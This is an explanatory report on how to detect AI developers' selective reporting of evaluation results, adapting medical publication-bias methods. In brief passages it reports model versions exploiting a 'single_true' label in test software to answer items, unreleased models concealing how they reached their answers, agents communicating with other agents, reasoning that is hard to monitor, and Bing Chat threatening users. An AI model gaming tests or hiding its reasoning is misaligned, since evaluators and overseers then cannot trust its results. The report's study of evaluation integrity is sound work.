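# Detecting selective reporting of AI capability and safety evaluations

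## What selective reporting of AI evaluations is

Selective reporting of AI evaluations occurs when a developer's decision to publish, delay, trim or withhold test results depends on the results themselves. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models, and much of what governments, customers and researchers know about those models comes from the results the companies choose to publish. Selective reporting can therefore make the public record misleading even if every number in it is correct.

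An evaluation is a test of what a model can do (a capability evaluation) or of whether it is safe to use (a safety evaluation), with a recorded result. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) names benchmarking, red-teaming and uplift studies as typical procedures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with a model's help.

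Developers publish a selection of these results in a system card, a document about a particular model that some call a model card or model report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on September 3, covers refusals of harmful requests, resistance to prompts written to get around those refusals, health advice, factual errors and how well the model keeps to limits set by users. It also describes the company's safeguards. By the end of September, OpenAI had logged revisions to the card on three dates, including a correction to health scores from a misconfigured test.

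Disclosure laws impose some duties, but the developer still decides most of what its evaluation reports include. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "a set of pre-deployment evaluations", and a later card compares two models on "almost all cyber evaluations we report". Both phrases are accurate, but readers can't tell from them how many other evaluations Anthropic ran.

### Five cases

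A result that an outsider would like to see can be missing, or of little use, for five reasons.

1. The developer never ran the test. OpenAI noticed in internal work that its agents (models carrying out tasks with tools) communicated with other agents belonging to the same user. None of the measurements in that part of the Astra card captures this tendency, as the company acknowledges there, and it is still developing evaluations of such behaviour.
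2. The developer ran the test and published no result. xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, replied to critics that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with something like building a biological weapon. He gave no results, according to Today Headline's *Elon Musk's xAI’s newest model, Grok 4*.
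3. The developer published the result late. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found safety results tied to a specific model for 31 of them. Only nine of the 31 had such results by launch, as reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.
4. The developer published part of the result, such as the best model variant, setting or metric. On its launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company claims 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. The same model scores 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies tools, memory and instructions.
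5. The developer described the result too vaguely to use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives the example of a model that scores "above human average" when the report never makes clear which humans.

Not running a test is a failure to test rather than selective reporting, because there is no result that could have influenced what the developer published. It may be the worse failure, but a duty to publish would not fix it. The distinction is less clear when a company avoids a test because it fears the result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes allegations by Meta employees that company lawyers advised researchers not to gather data on children using its virtual-reality devices. Even in such cases, the remedy is a duty to test, and comparing published with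 unpublished results would not reveal the problem.

Withholding results, or publishing them late, partially or vaguely, can be selective reporting, but isn't always. A company that publishes every system card three weeks after launch is slow but not selective. Its reporting would be selective if it took longer to publish the cards with bad news.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much room for argument partial publication leaves. OpenAI's launch table compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote discloses that OpenAI used its own harness for Astra. OpenAI had already defended the settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They let a model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations, which OpenAI considers closer to real use. That is a respectable reason for preferring the higher score, but it doesn't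 justify the comparison with Sol, whose score came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the mismatch and admits that the outlet had itself repeated the two scores without the caveat. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain but smaller than the one in OpenAI's table.

Developers can also report selectively through their choice of comparison model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi judges that Google's safety report compares the new model sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always wins. He also could not work out what some of the scores meant, even though the report has 217 pages. Staufer and colleagues had already measured this kind of vagueness in 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, scoring each from 0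 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine kinds of context. The average score was 0.86, but it was 0.35 for the access and resources that evaluators had and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid.

### Publication bias and time-lag bias

Publication bias distorts a body of published studies when a study's result affects whether it is published. Time-lag bias distorts it when unwelcome results come out later than welcome ones. Medical researchers have long worried about both. In 1998, for example, Misakian and Bero compared published and unpublished studies of passive smoking.

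Suppose a developer runs 40 safety evaluations, of which 30 go well and 10 go badly. If it publishes 27 of the good results and 5 of the bad ones, readers see 5 bad results among 32, about 16%, when the true share is 25%. If it instead publishes all 40 but holds the bad ones back for three months, the record is eventually complete, but it contains no bad results during those three months, while customers are deciding whether to adopt the model.

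### Why a gap in a system card proves nothing

The reader in the first example cannot know about the other eight evaluations. If she compiles her list from the system card, she will count 32 out of 32 evaluations as published. Withheld evaluations are missing from both her count of those published and her count of those run, so she will get a perfect score however many the developer withheld.

A reader may instead notice that an expected test is missing, but she can't tell from the card whether the developer never ran it or ran it and withheld the result. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 Chinese releases it reviewed, though the developers could have tested any of them privately. A test may also be missing for a harmless reason. OpenAI dropped two older evaluations from the Astra card because recent models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish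 between them.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a study by Facebook employees, who reported that hate speech fell substantially after the platform banned several key accounts. The company had presumably tried other measures over the years, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on one that failed. An outsider can't tell whether the bans were the first attempt or only the first attempt that worked. (They suspect the latter.)

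Detecting selective reporting therefore requires a list of evaluations from a source that does not depend on whether the results were published. Organising the public record better does not provide such a list. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that brings scattered evaluation results into one format, covers only what can be derived from published material, and acknowledges that the results it collects probably differ systematically from those it misses. Testimony can sometimes fill a gap. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that more than two dozen sources told Axios about unreleased models, some of which had concealed how they reached their answers. Such accounts establish that testing took place, but rarely identify the evaluation or its score.

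### Which results count as unfavourable

To show that a developer withholds unfavorable results, one must define which results are unfavorable. This is hard for AI because developers have to argue both that a model is safe enough to release and that it is good enough to buy.

Astra's hacking ability is the clearest example. OpenAI advertises a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's hacking ability also reached the Critical level in OpenAI's policy on severe risks, so the company had to strengthen its safeguards and make the released version refuse advanced security tasks. The high score helps sales but weakens the case that the model is safe, whereas a low score would have done the reverse.

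| Result | Case for release | Case for sale |
|---|---|---|
| High score on a dangerous-capability evaluation | Unfavourable | Favourable |
| Low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| Many failures on a safety evaluation | Unfavourable | Usually unfavourable |
| Few failures on a safety evaluation | Favourable | Usually favourable |

Before comparing published and withheld results, an analyst needs a rule for which results count as unfavourable, meaning that they would harm the developer's case for releasing or selling the model. Without one, the analyst could treat a high hacking score as boasting if the developer published it and as a hidden danger if the developer withheld it, so any pattern could look like selective reporting. The rule must specify whether it concerns release or sale. For release, a dangerous-capability result might count as unfavourable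 if it reaches the level at which the developer's own policy requires more safeguards, and a safety result might count if the model does worse than its predecessor. For sale, a capability result might count as unfavourable if the model falls behind its predecessor or a named rival. The analyst then classifies every result without knowing which ones the developer published.

The rule also helps avoid counting every omission as concealment. The two evaluations that OpenAI dropped from the card tested resistance to malicious instructions planted in outside content. OpenAI dropped them because models were doing too well, so the results did influence the decision, but they were favorable.

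### The argument from incentives

Developers have much to gain from selective reporting, which is reason to suspect that it favours them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the evidence about AI is already biased when it reaches policymakers, in part because the companies that regulation would affect produce and control so much of it. Its example of selective disclosure is Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on their causes because, in the paper's view, it had no public-relations interest in doing so. A government that insists on strong evidence of harm before it regulates may therefore be waiting for evidence that companies have reason to withhold. The paper concludes that the first rules should aim to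 bring evidence to light.

The Bing Chat case is weak evidence about selective reporting of evaluations because it concerns an incident, not a test result. Microsoft's silence in this one case also can't show that it would have published a more flattering story.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how the selection would work. Scientists at technology companies generally need approval to publish, and work that shows a benefit passes internal review more easily than work that shows a harm. The literature therefore tilts toward benefits without anyone committing fraud. Companies can also choose a convenient standard of proof. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a p-value below 0.1 (the p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect). Collaborations on the 2020 US election applied a stricter standard. The p-value for a 2.6%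 fall in votes for Trump among people who left the platform rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The corrected value missed the usual cut-off of 0.05 but would have met the one Meta used for benefits. The correction is good practice, but the more lenient standard for benefits deserves suspicion.

Most of this evidence comes from social media and from older industries such as tobacco and asbestos, so applying it to AI evaluations is an inference. AI developers also have some reason to be candid, because a reputation for safety helps them attract staff and customers (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*). They do publish some unfavourable results, as when OpenAI reported, on the launch page as well as in the system card, that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. An investigator can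 use the incentive argument to decide which direction of bias to look for, but not to establish that the bias exists.

### Innocent reasons for not publishing

Delaney and colleagues examined 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and considered why other work might stay unpublished. Details of a safeguard can help people who want to defeat it, and results can be useful to competitors or foreign governments. Sometimes nobody wants to do the work of writing a paper.

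Another worry is test contamination, where a test's public questions end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. OpenAI had a related concern about old software flaws, so it built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws at most three months old. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and 100% on the original, though the new tasks may simply be harder.

Cost and caution mostly explain why tests don't happen. A single ARC-AGI-3 run of Astra with the standard harness cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. Lack of time affects publication more directly, and not always neutrally. In interviews with Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), developers said that disclosing information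 such as data sources and costs loses priority unless it helps product adoption or compliance.

These reasons can justify withholding details of an evaluation, but usually not its result. Hazardous content is a good reason to withhold the method of a biological test, but seldom a reason to withhold whether the model crossed the developer's own threshold. A developer worried about contamination can keep the questions secret and still publish the score.

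Selective reporting can happen without any intent to mislead. For example, a developer might withhold results whenever the model's answers would be dangerous to print. The better a model does on a biological-weapons evaluation, the more dangerous its answers are, and the more the developer withholds. Publication then depends on the result, and the public record understates the danger.

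## How Misakian and Bero compared published with unpublished studies

For *Publication Bias and Research on Passive Smoking* (JAMA, 1998), Misakian and Bero compiled an independent list of studies by asking organisations that might have funded them. They then telephoned the researchers to find out what each study had found and whether it had been published. The article is a useful model because it covers both publication bias and time-lag bias.

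### The dispute over passive smoking

The study grew out of a dispute between scientists and the tobacco industry. After the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an assessment linking passive smoking to lung cancer, several tobacco companies sued the agency, claiming that publication bias, among other biases, could explain any association it had found. On this view, studies that found no extra lung cancer among smokers' spouses had gone unpublished, so the published studies exaggerated the danger.

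The published studies alone could not settle whether publication bias had affected research on passive smoking. Vandenbroucke (1988), in *Passive smoking and lung cancer*, checked whether small studies with unexciting findings were missing from the published results, and saw signs of bias only in the studies of men. Later statistical corrections depend on the assumed number of unpublished studies.

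Bero, Glantz and Rennie answered the companies in JAMA in 1994, arguing that the number of unpublished studies was unlikely to be large. Four years later, Misakian and Bero published a count that tested this claim.

In this dispute, the tobacco industry wanted null results, because a statistically significant finding (by convention, one with a p-value below 0.05) usually meant evidence of harm. The bias the industry complained of would have worked against it. Misakian and Bero sorted studies by statistical significance, which is different from sorting them by whether the result suited the funder.

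### From 89 funders to 61 studies

Misakian and Bero contacted 89 organisations that might have funded research on passive smoking, and 76 (85%) gave information. From this they identified the principal investigators of studies funded between 1981 and 1995. They located 78 eligible investigators, and 65 (83%) agreed to a semistructured telephone interview, which covers set topics but allows follow-up questions. Through the interviews, they found 61 studies of health effects in people or animals that met the criteria for the analysis, and 14 of these (23%) were unpublished.

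Funders are a good starting point for finding studies because they normally record a project when they agree to pay for it, before anyone knows the result. Misakian and Bero got their list of projects from funders and the results from the investigators.

Misakian and Bero counted a study as published if it had appeared or was in press in any publication, peer-reviewed or not, but they did not count studies reported only in a conference abstract. They measured time to publication from the start of funding, because it was hard to establish when a study had been completed. Their figure therefore includes the years spent doing the research as well as any delay in publishing it.

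### Analysing studies that are still unpublished

Fourteen studies had no publication date. Leaving them out would understate the delay before publication, because it would remove many of the slowest studies. Treating them as published on the day of the interview would also understate it. Each one is a censored observation. If funding began six years before the interview and nothing had been published by then, we know only that the time to publication is more than six years.

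The Kaplan-Meier curve uses this partial information to estimate the share of studies still unpublished after each length of time. In an invented example, an observer follows eight studies. Five are published, after 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7 years. The other three are 4, 6 and 8 years old and still unpublished when the observer stops looking.

| Years since start | Unpublished and under observation | Published at this point | Censored at this point | Estimated share still unpublished |
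|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 46.9% |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 23.4% |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 23.4% |

Whenever studies come out, the observer multiplies the previous share by the proportion that stayed unpublished. At year 3, two of the seven remaining studies appear, so the share falls from 87.5% to 87.5% × 5/7 = 62.5%. The study censored at year 4 doesn't lower the curve, because nobody has published it. It does leave the pool, so the publication at year 5 is one out of four rather than one out of five. In symbols, the share still unpublished at time t is

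S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over all publication times tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of studies that come out at tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still unpublished and under observation just before.

The median time to publication is the point at which the curve first falls to 50% or below, which here is 5 years. The five published studies alone have a median of 3 years, so ignoring the unpublished ones would understate the typical delay by 2 years.

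The method assumes that a study's removal from observation is unrelated to its chances of publication. This normally holds when observation ends on the interview date, since the interviewer picks that date, but it fails when a study drops out because its investigator would rather not discuss it.

To compare two groups of studies while allowing for other differences between them, researchers commonly use the Cox model. It concerns the hazard, which is the rate at which studies that are still unpublished come out at a given moment:

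h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate that can vary over time in any way, and the x's describe the study. For instance, x₁ could be 1 if the result is significant and 0 if it isn't, while x₂ could record whether the study was an experiment. The hazard ratio for significance is exp(β₁). A ratio of 1 means that significant and nonsignificant studies are published at the same rate, and a ratio of 2 means that, among studies still unpublished at any moment, the significant ones are being published at twice the rate of the others.

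A hazard ratio of 2 does not mean that twice as many studies eventually appear, or that they appear in half the time. In *Publication bias*, Stern and Simes (1997) followed medical studies from an Australian hospital and found a hazard ratio of 2.32 for significant compared with null results. After five years, an estimated 27% of the null studies had been published, leaving 73% unpublished. Under the Cox model, raising that unpublished share to the power of the hazard ratio gives the unpublished share of the significant studies: 0.73^2.32 is about 0.48. So about 52% of the significant studies should have been published by then, which matches the figure Stern and Simes give. That is nearly twice the null studies' 27%, rather than 2.32 times.

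The model also assumes that the ratio stays the same over time. If researchers held back null results for two years and then published them all at once, the ratio would be high at first and later fall below 1. A single average would hide this change, so the curves are worth checking as well as the ratio.

### A two-year delay

The median time to publication was 3 years (95% CI, 3 to 5) for studies with significant results and 5 years (95% CI, 4 to 7) for those without (P = 0.004). The confidence intervals overlap, but this does not contradict the low p-value, because a test on this kind of data normally compares the groups over the whole period rather than at the median alone.

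A more serious worry is that some other difference between the studies could explain the two-year gap. Time to publication also tended to differ for experiments, studies with 500 or fewer subjects, and studies of animals. Small laboratory experiments on animals are quick to do, and if they also produced significant results more often, the gap might have nothing to do with decisions to publish. Misakian and Bero therefore ran a multivariate analysis, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Only statistical significance (P = 0.001) and study design (P = 0.01) still predicted time to publication. In the studies of people, significance was the only predictor (P = 0.007).

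This makes the laboratory explanation unlikely, but measuring from the start of funding still can't separate slow research from reluctance to publish. Ioannidis separated the two in a study of 109 AIDS trials funded by a US government institute. From the start of enrolment, negative trials took a median of 6.5 years to be published and positive trials 4.3. After completion, researchers took 1.6 years to submit the negative trials and 1.0 to submit the positive ones, and journals then took 1.1 and 0.8 years to publish them. Medians can't simply be added, but less than half of the 2.2-year gap seems to have arisen after the trials ended. If passive smoking research was similar, part of the delay that Misakian and Bero measured was research time.

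Misakian and Bero found that 85% of studies with significant results were published, as were 86% of those with nonsignificant results. But only 14% of studies with mixed results were published. They classed a study's results as mixed if it had several main outcomes and at least one was significant.

The percentages are based on small numbers of studies. *Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts* (Song, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues, 2009), which pooled comparisons of this type, reports that 29 of 40 studies with significant or mixed results were published, as were 18 of 21 with nonsignificant results. The only breakdown of the 40 that fits the percentages is 28 published out of 33 significant studies and 1 out of 7 mixed ones. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how an analyst treats the seven mixed studies. The odds of publication are the number of published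 studies divided by the number of unpublished ones, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's.

| Treatment of the seven mixed studies | Significant studies published | Nonsignificant studies published | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as significant | 29 of 40 (73%) | 18 of 21 (86%) | 0.44 |
| Left out | 28 of 33 (85%) | 18 of 21 (86%) | 0.93 |
| Counted as nonsignificant | 28 of 33 (85%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 2.65 |

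The same 61 studies can suggest a bias against significant results, no bias or a bias against nonsignificant results. None of the three odds ratios is far enough from 1 to rule out chance. AI evaluations often produce several metrics, so a rule for which results count as unfavourable has to cover mixed results.

The findings partly support the tobacco companies. If null results take two years longer to publish, the newest literature at any given date will lean towards harm. But only three of the 21 null studies were still unpublished, which fits poorly with the idea of a large hidden stock of reassuring research. The findings don't directly answer the question about lung cancer, because the 61 studies covered other health effects and included work on animals.

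### How much the interviews could have missed

Misakian and Bero lost some studies at each step, since 85% of funders replied and 83% of investigators then answered. The interviews therefore covered about 71% of the research (0.85 × 0.83), assuming that the two losses were independent and that the funders who did not reply had paid for about as much research, on average, as those who did.

That second assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. The 89 organisations were only potential funders, so some of the 13 that gave no information may have had nothing to report, and coverage could be as high as 83%. If each of the 13 instead supported three times as many investigators as the average funder that replied, the replies would account for only 66% of the research, and coverage would drop to about 55%.

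If the 71% is accurate, the 61 studies come from a total of about 86, and about 25 are missing. The unpublished share would be 16% if all 25 had been published and 45% if none had. The observed 23% is closer to the lower figure, but there is some reason to think the true share is higher, because investigators have less to gain from talking about a project they abandoned.

Even 71% is probably too high. The response rate of 83% covers only the investigators whom Misakian and Bero could locate, so it excludes those who had moved, retired or died. The list also omitted research that had no separate funding or was funded by an organisation outside the 89.

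Self-report adds another kind of error, because an interviewer can check the result of a published study against the article, but for an unpublished one she usually has only the investigator's word, perhaps ten years later. If three of the five investigators with unpublished "significant" studies had misremembered null results, the true publication rate for nonsignificant studies would be 18 out of 24 (75%) instead of 18 out of 21 (86%). The rate for significant studies would be 93% instead of 85%, so two nearly equal rates would become 18 points apart. Random mistakes about the results would tend to make a real difference look smaller, but mistakes that are more common among unpublished studies can create a false one.

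Misakian and Bero approached funders of passive smoking research in general, so their findings describe the field as a whole and are not evidence that tobacco companies withheld results. It would be wrong to cite the study as an investigation of industry research without knowing what share of the 61 studies industry had funded.

The method is also harder to apply to companies. In academic medicine, one organisation often pays for a study, another runs it and a journal publishes it, so an outsider who gets no answer from one can ask the next. An AI developer that tests its own model and publishes a system card fills all three roles, so if it refuses, the outsider has no one else to ask.

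### Ethics committee files

Medical researchers have used several other independent lists, each of which provides information that interviews with funded investigators do not. The counts below come from Song and colleagues, who treated a result as positive if it was significant, favourable or important by the original study's standard.

| Source of the list | Comparison | Positive studies published | Other studies published | Odds ratio |
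|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research funders | Misakian and Bero | 29 of 40 (73%) | 18 of 21 (86%) | 0.44 |
| Ethics committee | Stern and Simes, studies with significance tests | 99 of 146 (68%) | 27 of 72 (38%) | 3.51 |
| Conference abstracts | Klassen | 162 of 235 (69%) | 93 of 187 (50%) | 2.24 |
| Drug regulator | Turner and colleagues | 37 of 38 (97%) | 14 of 36 (39%) | 58.14 |
| Drug regulator | Rising, Bacchetti and Bero | 102 of 124 (82%) | 25 of 39 (64%) | 2.60 |

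Song and colleagues found that the disagreement among studies that follow research from its beginning came from the passive smoking study alone. They suggest that significance may matter differently for passive smoking than for other subjects. The study's treatment of mixed results probably also contributed to the disagreement.

An ethics committee has to approve research on people before it starts, so its files include studies whether or not they were later completed or published. Stern and Simes took 748 studies that the committee of the Royal Prince Alfred Hospital in Sydney had approved between 1979 and 1988. In 1992 they sent a questionnaire to the principal investigators and received answers about 520 studies (70%). Of these, 321 had results, and 218 of those had used tests of significance.

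The well-known median times from approval to publication come from those 218 studies and are 4.8 years for significant studies and 8.0 years for null studies. For the 130 clinical trials among them, the medians were 4.7 and 8.0 years, with a hazard ratio of 3.13. Adjusting for research design and funding source made little difference.

Stern and Simes started from a list of proposals, so they could identify the 100 studies that had never begun, most often for lack of money, and the 70 that the researchers had abandoned. Six of the abandoned studies were clinical trials that stopped because their early results were negative, and a survey of completed research would have missed them.

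Studies with borderline results (a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10) had the lowest publication rate. Researchers published 4 of 20, compared with 23 of 52 clearly null studies. This recalls the mixed results in the passive smoking study and suggests that an ambiguous finding may be harder to publish than a clear negative. But the numbers are small, and in a similar study of research approved in Oxford, borderline and null results had almost the same publication rate (35% and 34%).

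The files also show that the gap arose mainly from what investigators chose to submit. They submitted 78% of the significant studies to journals but only 54% of the null ones. Of the submitted studies, 87% of the significant ones and 82% of the null ones were published or in press. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in their pooled results. Positive studies had 2.78 times the odds of publication when studies were tracked from the start of research, but only 1.06 times when they were tracked from submission to a journal. Researchers may hold back null results because they expect editors to reject them. But a developer that posts system cards on its own website doesn't face a journal editor, so the medical evidence suggests investigating the developer's own choice of what to report.

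Ethics files identify studies but often not their results, so Stern and Simes still had to rely on investigators' answers, as interview studies do, and investigators with older studies were less likely to reply. There is also no normal publication rate against which to judge a shortfall. *Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees* (2014) combined 17 research projects of this kind and found that 46% of approved studies had been published in a journal. The rates varied so much that one would expect the rate for a new set of studies to be anywhere between 22% and 72%. If half of an organisation's studies are unpublished, that alone doesn't show that the organisation is unusually secretive.

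### Conference abstracts

Researchers often present results at a conference before publishing them, which leaves a written record. Klassen (2002) searched the proceedings of a major American paediatric meeting from 1992 to 1995 and found abstracts of 447 randomised trials. Only 264 of the trials (59%) later appeared as full articles. Of the published trials, 64% favoured the new therapy, compared with 43.5% of the unpublished trials.

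The mean effect size, a measure of how much better patients did on the new treatment, was 0.74 in the published trials and 0.05 in the unpublished ones. If every trial contributed to these averages, the mean for all 447 was about 0.46. A doctor who read only the journals would then have seen an average effect about 60% larger than the average across all the trials.

Investigators interviewed several years after a trial may remember that it "didn't work", but hardly any will reliably recall the effect size. The abstract preserves it, and also provides a fixed version to compare with the article. In 5% of the published trials, the conclusion about whether the treatment worked had changed between the abstract and the article.

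However, the list starts only after the conference has chosen which abstracts to accept. Koren and colleagues examined 58 abstracts about cocaine use in pregnancy that researchers had submitted to the annual meetings of the Society for Pediatric Research, whose proceedings Klassen searched. The society accepted 57% of those that reported harm and 11% of those that found no effect. Selection like this removes many null results before the list begins, which may explain why Song and colleagues found less bias with lists of conference abstracts, where the pooled odds ratio was 1.70, than with lists that began at an earlier stage of research.

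### Drug regulators' files

A company that wants to sell a new drug must submit its trials to a regulator. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files therefore include results that the company may not have wanted to publish, along with the agency's judgement of them. Turner and colleagues (2008) used the files on 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials. The FDA regarded 38 trials as positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the 36 trials it regarded as negative or questionable, 14 were published.

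Turner and colleagues also compared the articles with the FDA's reviews and judged that 11 of those 14 presented the result as if it were positive. A reader of the journals would have seen 48 apparently positive trials out of 51 (94%), while the FDA counted 38 out of 74 (51%). Investigators in a telephone survey could truthfully have said that all 11 trials were published, so the survey would have missed the change, which only a separate record of the results could reveal.

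Antidepressants may be an extreme case. Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008) examined efficacy trials from all the new drug applications the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002, and found that companies published 82% of those with favourable results and 64% of the rest. That gives an odds ratio of 2.60, compared with 58 for the antidepressant trials. The 58 is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 7 to 473, because only one positive trial was unpublished. Song and colleagues pooled four comparisons based on regulators' files and got an odds ratio of 5.00, the highest for any kind of list. They warn that this figure may not be typical, because two of the four comparisons concerned antidepressants.

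Regulators' files are also likely to be missing the worst results. Rising and colleagues could include only approved drugs, and a company that gives up on a drug may never apply for approval. Records from Finland's drug regulator partly avoid this problem, because companies notified it of trials as they planned them. Among the trials notified in 1987 whose fate researchers could establish, 47% of those with positive results were published, compared with 33% of those with inconclusive results and 11% of those with negative results.

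### Documents released in litigation

Lawsuits sometimes force a company to hand over internal documents, which can include records of trials it never reported. The standard example is gabapentin, an epilepsy drug sold by Parke-Davis and later by Pfizer. The companies had promoted it for unapproved uses, and the resulting litigation led to the release of trial protocols and research reports. Vedula, Bero and colleagues (2009) found documents on 20 trials of such uses, 12 of which had been published. In 8 of those 12, the published main outcome differed from the one in the protocol.

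A company can publish a failed trial as a success by switching its main outcome. Interviews are a hard way to detect this, because the people answering the questions are the ones who made the switch. A regulator's file doesn't help if the company never sought approval for the use being tested. The protocol shows whether the outcome was switched, because it was written before there were any results and states what the researchers planned to measure.

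Litigation produces the most revealing records of any of these sources, but also the least representative, because they come from companies that somebody had grounds to sue and lawyers ask for documents that help their case. These records can prove that a particular company hid or altered particular results, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often companies do so.

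## Listing the evaluations an AI developer has run

An outsider checking an AI developer has to assemble the list of evaluations herself, because she has no ethics committee's files to start from. Some of her sources are stronger evidence than others that a test took place.

Each entry on the list is one evaluation of one version of a model. Versions matter because developers reuse names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, for example, distinguishes two models called GPT-5.6 Sol by their month of release. An entry should also record who ran the test, when, with which harness and safeguards, and where the analyst learned of it.

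### Confirmed, promised and expected evaluations

An evaluation is confirmed if there is evidence that somebody ran it on that model, promised if the developer said it would run it, and expected if practice with earlier models or at comparable developers suggests that it would be run. The grade determines what a missing result means. If a confirmed evaluation has no published result, somebody has a result that the public hasn't seen. If a promised one is missing, the developer has broken or postponed a promise. If an expected one is missing, the analyst has grounds only to ask the developer about it.

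| Source, strongest first | Usual grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators and benchmark maintainers | Confirmed | They know only about their own tests |
| Court records and press reports | Confirmed | They are rare and often too vague to identify the test |
| The developer's safety framework | Promised | It names kinds of risk rather than tests |
| The developer's earlier system cards | Expected | Developers retire old tests |
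| Rivals' system cards | Expected | Rivals may have different priorities |

Outside evaluators are the best source because they ran the tests. OpenAI names several in the Astra system card, including SecureBio for biology, Irregular for hacking and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for how easily a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. A developer still chooses which outside results to include in its card, so an evaluator's own publication is better evidence. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks many companies' models, published its own breakdown of Astra's scores.

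Passing remarks can also confirm that a test was run. In its contribution to the Astra card, UK AISI complains that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing "on long simulated cyber trajectories", so it must have run Astra through simulated cyberattacks. But the only outside results in OpenAI's section on hacking ability come from Irregular. The analyst should list the simulations as confirmed, with no result in that section, and then look for a report from the institute itself. UK AISI also states that it could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it acts with tools. These tests need a separate label, since an unfinished test may have no result to withhold.

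A composite score shows that several tests were run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists ten tests that Artificial Analysis combined into its Intelligence Index. An analyst who finds an index score for a model can infer that Artificial Analysis ran every test in that version of the index on the model.

Court records can identify a study precisely, as the gabapentin documents do. For AI, press reports are easier to find than court records, but they usually give less detail. For example, the analyst could not name any evaluation from Dan Hendrycks's remark about Grok 4.

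A safety framework is a developer's policy for testing for severe risks. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, OpenAI promised in its framework to publish "capability evaluations for each Tracked Category", which covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI assigns the earlier models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) a risk level in all three categories. It does the same for Astra and gives test results for each category. OpenAI has therefore kept its promise for Astra, but it could have replaced any of the tests with another and still kept it. Anthropic's commitment to release "key information" about its evaluations, without sensitive details, is even harder to break.

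Earlier system cards name particular tests, but a developer may have good reasons to drop them. The contents list of the GPT-5.5 card from OpenAI includes these cyber and self-improvement evaluations, among others:

- VulnLMP, which OpenAI has since replaced with automated benchmarks and assessments by experts.
- OPQA, a set of questions on diagnosing problems in AI research. On review, OpenAI found that some could not be solved under test conditions.
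- Monorepo-Bench, a software-engineering test on which models were getting close to the maximum score.
- MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions that OpenAI has revised and still uses.
- A cyber range, which tests whether a model can carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. OpenAI's section on Astra's hacking ability neither reports a result nor explains the omission.

The analyst should list the cyber range as an expected evaluation for Astra. OpenAI may have retired it with GPT-5.6, so the analyst should check that model's card before drawing any conclusion from the range's absence. The GPT-5.5 card also had sections on cyber tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. UK AISI has said it ran some on Astra, so those go on the list as confirmed, and a CAISI test goes on it as expected.

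When OpenAI retired two biology tests, it reported Astra's results on them one last time and explained what was wrong with them. In one, the model had to pick the protein that would bind to a target from five candidates, without being told that exactly one was right. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI also said it may retire two more biology tests, so an analyst who finds them missing from a future card would already have an explanation.

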